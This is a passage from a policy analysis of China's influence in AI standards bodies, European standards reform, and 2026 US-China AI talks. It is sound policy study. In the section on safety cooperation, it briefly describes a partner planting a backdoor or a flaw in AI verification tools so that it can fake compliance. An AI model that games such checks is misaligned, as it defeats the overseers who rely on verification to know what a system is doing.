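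ITIF doesn't count the firms that withdrew or the standards that were harmed, and as an advocate of open standards bodies it had reason to stress the harm. Even so, the mechanism is clear and would apply in SC 42. China's national body has a right to take part, so a rule that barred Americans from meetings with listed Chinese companies would exclude the Americans. The episode is strong evidence against careless export controls but weaker evidence about organised voting, which doesn't exclude anyone from meetings.

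### Europe's mixed position

The European Union has tightened control over its own standards while continuing to talk to China. In its standardisation strategy of February 2022, the European Commission objected to the voting power of large non-European companies in some European bodies, mainly ETSI, the telecoms standards institute, where companies vote directly. Under a regulation adopted that December, only national standards bodies from the EU and the wider European Economic Area can make the key decisions on standards the Commission requests, from accepting the request to approving the final text. Huawei can still send experts and drafts, but it can no longer vote on those decisions.

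American companies lost the same votes, even though the EU and the US were then coordinating on standards in the Trade and Technology Council. The reform therefore protects European control against any outsider.

Control of these votes matters especially for AI because the AI Act relies heavily on harmonised standards. CEN and CENELEC, the organisations writing them, missed their original deadline of April 2025. In November 2025, when none had yet been cited in the Official Journal, the Commission proposed delaying the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Delay also gives European drafters a reason to borrow finished text from SC 42, where China helps to write it.

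Germany has a longer history of direct cooperation. In 2011 its economics ministry and China's standards administration set up a joint standards commission, which has worked on subjects including electric vehicles and digital manufacturing. German carmakers and machine builders sell a great deal in China, and a common plug or data format saves them from making two versions of a product. The same reasoning applies to AI that monitors a production line, but less well to chatbots, because the two countries disagree about what output to allow.

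In July 2026 Sebastian Hallensleben, chair of the European committee on AI standards, told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that European work was shifting from regulatory compliance towards measurable quality and testing methods. European participants also met China's mirror committee and the China Electronics Standardization Institute, a state body. CEN-CENELEC says they discussed possible cooperation on AI governance, testing and methods for writing standards, but announces no joint project.

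These talks are compatible with the voting reform, since Europeans can compare test methods with Chinese experts without giving them a vote on a harmonised standard. Combining the two is more practical than what either side of the American debate usually proposes, but it depends on a legal power over standards that the US government lacks.

### The safety argument

A dangerous AI system built in one country can cause harm in another, for example through a cyberattack. The safety case for cooperation is based on this shared risk, and it would hold even if China were manipulating standards bodies for commercial gain.

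Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, cite a precedent from the early 1960s, when the United States shared with the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. An accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets.

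AI cooperation is not always so easy to contain. Bucknall and colleagues identify four risks:

- The work may advance dangerous AI capabilities everywhere.
- It may help a rival catch up.
- It may expose other national secrets, such as weaknesses in digital infrastructure.
- It may give a partner the chance to do harm, for instance by planting a backdoor.

They apply these tests to four areas of research and judge verification and shared protocols more suitable than infrastructure and evaluations.

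**Verification** means checking a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power a developer used to train it. Confirming the figure does not usually make the model better. But inspectors might learn about a data centre's security, and a partner could build a flaw into the verification tools that later lets it fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in public and paying people who find bugs. They also cite the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over one another's territory with sensors of an agreed resolution, so each country knew in advance how much the others could see.

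**Protocols** are written procedures and best practices, and come closest to what SC 42 does. They mostly record what both sides already know, so there is little to leak. Bucknall and colleagues include standards for protecting model weights (the files that contain a trained model) and for reporting incidents. Incident reporting would require countries to agree on what counts as an "AI incident", how serious one must be to be reported, what the report contains and who receives it. They warn that governments and companies may still steer the process to serve their own interests.

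**Infrastructure** covers shared computing clusters and software tools. A partner could use a cluster meant for safety research to build something harmful, or tamper with the tools. General software for running tests is less of a concern.

Sharing **evaluations** of dangerous capabilities can help a rival improve its models. To find out how dangerous a model is, testers try to draw out its best performance, and the rival can use the same techniques to make its own model more capable. A good test of hacking ability also gives developers a score to aim for, and it may require information about cyber weapons or defences that no government wants to share.

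The popular idea of shared safety tests faces different obstacles depending on what the tests measure. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that rivals could work together on less sensitive evaluations, such as how often a model produces false or biased content. But China and the West are most likely to clash over values on these tests, since Chinese regulators treat some political speech as unsafe. Tests of whether a model can help someone make biological weapons involve less disagreement about values but far more secrets. Agreeing on what counts as an AI incident and researching whether tests measure what they are meant to avoid most of both problems, so they look like the best places to start.

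### The US-China talks of 2026

Washington and Beijing opened a channel for some of this in the autumn of 2026. They held their first AI dialogue under this arrangement during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), which quotes China's commerce ministry. Roytburg (2026) noted in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that Donald Trump was publicly rejecting such guardrails at the time.

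Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September formalized the dialogue. According to the Chinese list of results in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the two governments would exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, meet again in November and set up a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House's account, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), closely matches this. Neither account of the AI agreement includes technical standards, joint tests or a definition of an incident.

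The last omission could matter in practice. Without a definition, each government decides for itself whether it has to report an incident such as a Chinese model breaking into an American company's network during a test. The name of the technology is also unsettled. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but China's English-language list uses "AI".

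CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. In October, officials were discussing AI cooperation as a possible result of the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen, according to The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026).

That November meeting produced an understanding about weapons. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that no major operation should begin without a human involved. In the same interview, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he called Chinese models used in cyberattacks "dangerous" and defended tighter limits on chips. *Trump and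 Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) pointed out that neither government had explained how the agreement would work.

The talks support the claim that rivals can discuss AI risks while restricting each other's technology, but they don't yet show that the two countries can write a standard together. An incident channel would be a natural place to use a shared standard, and SC 42 or a smaller group of experts could draft the definition of an incident without waiting for another summit.

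### Leaks and legitimacy

Critics of joint safety work worry that China will learn more than it gives. Bucknall and colleagues propose addressing this by choosing topics where both sides already have the knowledge. The West can also learn from China. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) cites former officials who say that safety talks give Washington insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. This is plausible, but Beijing can expect the same benefit, and the two sides cannot both learn more than they reveal, so the case for cooperation has to rest on the safety gains.

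Another objection is that joint work lends Beijing legitimacy. Chinese officials could present a shared standard as Western approval of how China governs AI, including its censorship. Bucknall and colleagues do not include this among their four risks, and advocates of cooperation have answered it less fully. How much legitimacy China gains probably depends on the text. China is already a full member of SC 42, so another jointly written document there adds little to its standing. A broad declaration on "safe AI" signed by heads of government would be more useful to Beijing, especially if it left "safe" undefined. A form for reporting incidents would be much harder to present as an endorsement of Chinese censorship.

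## What the record shows about China's influence

The cases for contesting and for cooperating with China's role both depend on how much influence China has, but even basic counts of the standards it has led differ. In November 2026, China's market regulator claimed that China had led work on 78 international AI standards. Eleven months earlier, SESEC's *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025) credited experts from China's mirror committee with leading six published SC 42 standards and five unfinished ones.

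### Does participation become control?

The two figures measure different things. According to Xinhua, the regulator's total covers 29 foundational standards, on subjects such as data governance and human-computer interaction, and 49 standards for particular sectors, such as smart cities and manufacturing. Fifteen technical bodies worked on the sector standards, so much of this work probably took place outside SC 42. The total may also include drafts. The regulator says China "has jointly developed" a guideline on generative AI risks with other countries, but ISO's catalogue still lists it as a committee draft.

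SC 42's own catalogue, which contains 43 published documents and 49 projects in progress, gives a better denominator. ISO has since published one of SESEC's five unfinished standards, so Chinese experts have led seven of the 43, or 16%. The regulator's figure of 78 exceeds the number of documents SC 42 has published, so the claim isn't about SC 42.

Officials also have a reason to count generously. CIRA found that Chinese committees send the national standards administration forms listing how many international standards they led, how many they took part in and how many posts they held. Outsiders cannot easily check these counts, because ISO doesn't publish the nationality of a standard's authors.

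Even within SC 42, it is unclear which standards China led. CIRA says Huawei led ISO/IEC 20546, a big-data vocabulary that SESEC leaves off its list. CIRA also repeats a claim by the China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI) that China was lead author of the whole family of big-data documents, although the group that drafted them had an American convenor. Counting the five of those documents in SC 42's catalogue as Chinese raises China's share to 28%.

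| Measure | China | SC 42 total | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published documents | 7 | 43 | 16% |
| Published documents, with all five on big data | 12 | 43 | 28% |
| Projects in progress | 4 | 49 | 8% |
| Working group convenors | 2 | 5 | 40% |

China's share of projects in progress may be higher than stated, because SESEC's list dates from December 2025 and Chinese experts may have started others since then. In 2022 CIRA counted a Chinese editor on five of SC 42's 32 projects, or 16%, and concluded that China was not particularly influential there. Four new Chinese-led projects would bring today's share back to 16%.

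Only two of the seven published documents are full international standards. One describes a process for managing data quality and the other an architecture for knowledge engineering. Three are technical specifications, which have a lower status, and two are technical reports, which set no requirements.

CIRA argues that China's influence often comes from writing the vocabularies and architectures that later standards build on. But SC 42's main AI vocabulary and its risk management guidance both had editors from Germany, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024). Of the 11 projects whose editors SC 42 reappointed in 2020, one had an editor from China.

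China has 40% of the working group convenors, but so does Ireland. Irish experts run the groups on foundational standards and trustworthiness, under appointments that ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (2024) approved in October 2024. China's two groups cover data and computational methods, though an American still convened the data group in November 2024. The American standards institute runs SC 42's secretariat, and an American, Wael Diab, chairs the committee until the end of 2027, according to ISO. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *2025 Q4 Newsletter* (2026) names another American, Laura Lindsay, as chair-elect of the parent committee, JTC 1.

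Holding a convenor's post seems to go with leading more projects. In the subcommittee on the internet of things, CIRA found that four of the five Chinese-led projects concerned digital twins, the subject of a working group with a Chinese convenor. But the post may result from the work as much as cause it. In the same field, Chinese organisations led the general reference architecture without holding any significant leadership role.

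Smart cities are the clearest case of China's participation turning into leadership. In 2013, China proposed that JTC 1 study smart cities. It led the study group and then, at least until CIRA wrote in 2022, supplied every convenor and secretary of the working group that replaced it. China has not gained comparable leadership in SC 42.

China's influence is still growing overall. SESEC's *SAC/TC28 Plenary Meeting* (2025) credits China with leading 69 JTC 1 standards since 2021, compared with 32 in the previous five years. According to CIRA, Chinese convenorships across ISO rose from 75 in 2012 to 226 in 2021, while American ones fell from 534 to 421. China's role has grown a great deal from a low starting point, and in AI it remains one of several active countries.

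### Are the rules abused?

The most specific accusation of cheating concerns telecoms. Sheehan and Feldgoise cite a 2021 Wall Street Journal report that Chinese participants in two standards meetings were told to vote for Huawei's proposal, and call this a blatant violation of standards bodies' norms and rules.

The same tactic would help less in SC 42. China's national body has only one vote there, so instructing ten Chinese companies would not add any. Pressure could matter more in the working groups, which decide by consensus. More than 100 Chinese experts have registered for SC 42's groups, and if their employers told them all to support one draft, a convenor might think they had each reached that view independently.

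Sheehan and Feldgoise drew on the 15 American submissions to NIST to judge how common manipulation is. One submission described an instance of undue Chinese influence, and two more asserted that the problem existed but described no case. American standards professionals told Sheehan and Feldgoise privately that such incidents were exceptions and that Chinese participants did not regularly coordinate.

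This evidence is useful but limited. Most submissions were made on behalf of many companies, so one complaint in 15 is a poor measure of how often manipulation happens. Some companies may have kept quiet because they feared retaliation in China or a clumsy response from Washington. The comments also date from 2021, before SC 42 had published most of its standards. Sheehan and Feldgoise call their conclusion tentative.

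Chinese subsidies encourage many weak proposals, which are a nuisance but break no rules. According to CIRA, some people in standards work told researchers that Chinese participants rarely block others' proposals.

### Proposals and elections at the ITU

Chinese activity is greatest in volume at ITU-T. Members send its study groups "contributions", which range from new drafts to corrections. Chinese organisations sponsored or co-sponsored 29% of them in 2012 and 53% in 2021, according to CIRA, as their annual number grew from 448 to 1,055. The American share stayed at around 10%.

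The volume of proposals matters at ITU-T because it rarely rejects any outright. Of 2,766 projects between 2017 and 2022, CIRA found only two with the status "not approved". That count excludes drafts that a group stopped working on, such as the facial recognition text. In AI, Chinese organisations edited or supported 19 of the 28 projects that ITU-T began in the study period starting in 2017. They supplied editors for 11 of the 19 AI projects in the next study period, and the sole editor of a roadmap for future AI standards was Chinese.

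China does less well when leadership posts are limited. In the study period that began in 2017, it supplied a lead or associate expert for 56 of the 81 topics on ITU-T's agenda, but several people can share that role. In the next period, it held only one of the 11 study group chairs.

The ITU's elections in Doha in November 2026 fit this pattern. Doreen Bogdan-Martin, the American secretary-general, won a second term with 164 of 173 votes (Pham, 2026, *ITU re-elects Doreen Bogdan-Martin for second term as secretary-general*). She ran unopposed, and Japan's Seizo Onoe will head the standards bureau (Alexander, 2026, *ITU Shatters Glass Ceiling*). China won seats on the ITU's Council, which controls the budget, and on the board that interprets radio regulations.

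Mok (2025), in *The US Aims to Win the AI Race*, thought Beijing might feel confident enough to nominate a candidate from the developing world against Bogdan-Martin, but no challenger appeared. An uncontested election is a poor measure of how many governments prefer Washington to Beijing, but at most nine of those voting withheld their support. Either China backed the American or few others joined it in opposing her. Chinese candidates can win such contests, since Zhao Houlin was secretary-general until the end of 2022.

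Governments and companies write the standards in the study groups, not the secretary-general or the standards director. China is strongest in those groups, so the Doha results do not cancel out its lead in proposals. The conference also made AI standards for security and interoperability a priority for the next four years, according to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*. Western companies that have stopped attending will have less say in that work.

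### Do developing countries adopt Chinese AI standards?

China has signed many agreements with Belt and Road countries on recognising each other's standards, but a ministry can sign one without changing any law, tender or product. Sheehan and Feldgoise consider the agreements largely ceremonial and report that Chinese standards experts themselves see "no substance" in them.

Sheehan and Feldgoise found documented cases of lock-in only in a handful of overseas railways. Chinese lenders and builders often require a railway to follow Chinese specifications, and afterwards Chinese companies may be the only ones that make compatible equipment. The country then depends on them for maintenance for decades. None of these cases involves AI, although Sheehan and Feldgoise were writing in early 2023, before most governments had bought any generative AI. They also acknowledge that lock-in could be widespread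 but poorly publicised.

Beijing probably knows more than it has published. The reporting forms that CIRA examined include questions on how many Chinese national standards foreign standards bodies and regional organisations use, and how many appear in important projects abroad, but CIRA found little official writing on the results of this work. If the numbers for AI were impressive, the regulator would have good reason to announce them, as it did with the 78.

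Chinese companies' complaints also suggest that formal adoption of Chinese standards abroad is limited. In April 2026, CESI brought together more than 30 standards leaders and experts from Huawei, Alibaba, SenseTime and other organisations in Beijing. SESEC's *SAC/SC42 (Artificial Intelligence) April Updates* (2026) reports that they discussed the trouble Chinese AI companies have abroad, where their products don't always match international standards and the companies are slow to adapt to local rules. Exporters would have less of this trouble if their customers already followed Chinese standards. But some of it may come from Europe and other rich markets, and that trouble would be weak evidence about adoption in Africa or Southeast Asia.

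De facto standards can spread without any of these formal steps. A city that buys a Chinese surveillance system also gets its data formats and interfaces, and may have to replace much of the system to switch suppliers. CIRA expected China to keep making such gains.

Open-weight models create a weaker tie. A government agency that downloads a Chinese model gets its trained behaviour, including any refusal to discuss certain political topics. But the agency can retrain the model, or switch its software to another, at far less cost than rebuilding a railway. The tie grows stronger if the agency also buys Chinese chips and software tools that work best together. Lock-in therefore has to be measured by the cost of switching away from a model, since download figures only measure its popularity.

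Anyone worried about developing countries would learn more from their tenders and regulations than from the list of Chinese convenors.

### Does the content converge?

Chinese and international standards on how organisations should manage AI risk are already close. In October 2025, China published GB/T 46347-2025, a voluntary national standard for assessing how well organisations handle these risks. It divides the work into planning, communication, assessment, treatment, monitoring and review, then scores the organisation and assigns it a level. Its description of the process draws on ISO/IEC 23894, SC 42's guidance on AI risk management.

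ISO/IEC 23894 became a European standard in 2024. SESEC therefore expects companies that have prepared for the EU's AI Act to find significant overlap with the Chinese text, and thinks one risk management process could serve both.

The overlap has limits. GB/T 46347-2025 doesn't adopt the international standard, even in modified form. It adds its own scoring model and draws on the AI Safety Governance Framework from TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee. The risks it covers include discrimination, privacy violations, deepfakes and "information cocoons", in which an algorithm shows people only what they already like. Most of these risks would be familiar to EU policymakers. CESI has announced pilot assessments in software, internet services, finance and defence. SESEC warns that compliance could become a practical condition of doing business in China.

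TC260 issued version 2.0 of its framework in September 2025, about three weeks before GB/T 46347-2025 came out, so the standard probably draws mainly on the earlier version. The new version covers dangers that also worry Western safety researchers, such as AI helping people make weapons and humans losing control of AI.

TC260's security standard for generative AI, which bars content that violates "core socialist values", is much further from international practice. It requires developers to keep such content out of both the training data and the model's answers. An American or European company could use mostly the same risk management process as a Chinese competitor and still be unable to accept this rule.

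The difference comes from the law behind the standards. SESEC's *Landscape of Artificial Intelligence Security Standards in China* (2024) lists 43 current and planned projects in China's AI security standards system, which is meant to support regulations such as the interim measures on generative AI services. In December 2025, China's mirror committee also published three standards on large models, including one on testing, to support the same measures. Siemens was the only foreign company that helped write the first two. Describing the mirror committee as international-minded and TC260 as political is therefore too simple.

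China has also directly adopted some of SC 42's standards. SESEC's *Report on SAC/SC42 Plenary Meeting 2025* (2025) identifies two, on AI terminology and management systems. But Chinese officials want more independence in testing. At the December 2025 meeting, CESI's Yang Lei said China had relied on foreign chips, models and test methods but was moving towards a "closed-loop" system in which it would develop all three at home.

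ISO/IEC TS 25568, a China-led technical specification on the risks of generative AI, shows more about convergence than any other draft. It is the one the regulator was describing in November. ISO/IEC's *Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems* (2026) describes the project's scope as the sources of risk, the people they affect, and ways to analyse and control them. The committee ballot on the draft opened on 8 May 2026. DIN, the German standards institute, lists the project under SC 42's working group on trustworthiness, one of the two with an Irish convenor.

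Experts from Alibaba Cloud contribute to the international draft and are the main drafters of a proposed Chinese national standard on the same subject, which uses the international text as its framework. But an Alibaba Cloud expert told the mirror committee in December 2025 that the international draft's technical specifications were unlikely to be directly applicable in China. SESEC expects the changes to be so substantial that the Chinese standard won't count even as a modified adoption.

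If China controlled the drafting of TS 25568, it would have little need to rewrite the specification at home. Most likely, China can lead the project but has not filled it with requirements specific to Chinese law, either because other countries would object or because its experts never tried. SESEC doesn't list the planned changes. Political content is the obvious guess, but some changes may be ordinary adjustments to local rules, like those Europe makes when it writes its own standards for the AI Act.

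Influence could also run the other way, from China's national standard to the international one. Many Chinese experts at the meeting wanted to publish the national standard first, to gain a first-mover advantage. They could then bring its wording back to SC 42 as tested practice. Other countries can compare the two texts as they appear and object to anything carried over from the Chinese one.

SC 42 has also started work on what data an AI incident report should contain. The project isn't among those SESEC credits to China. It is at an early stage, so Chinese and Western experts could still agree on a common form before each side has a national version to defend.
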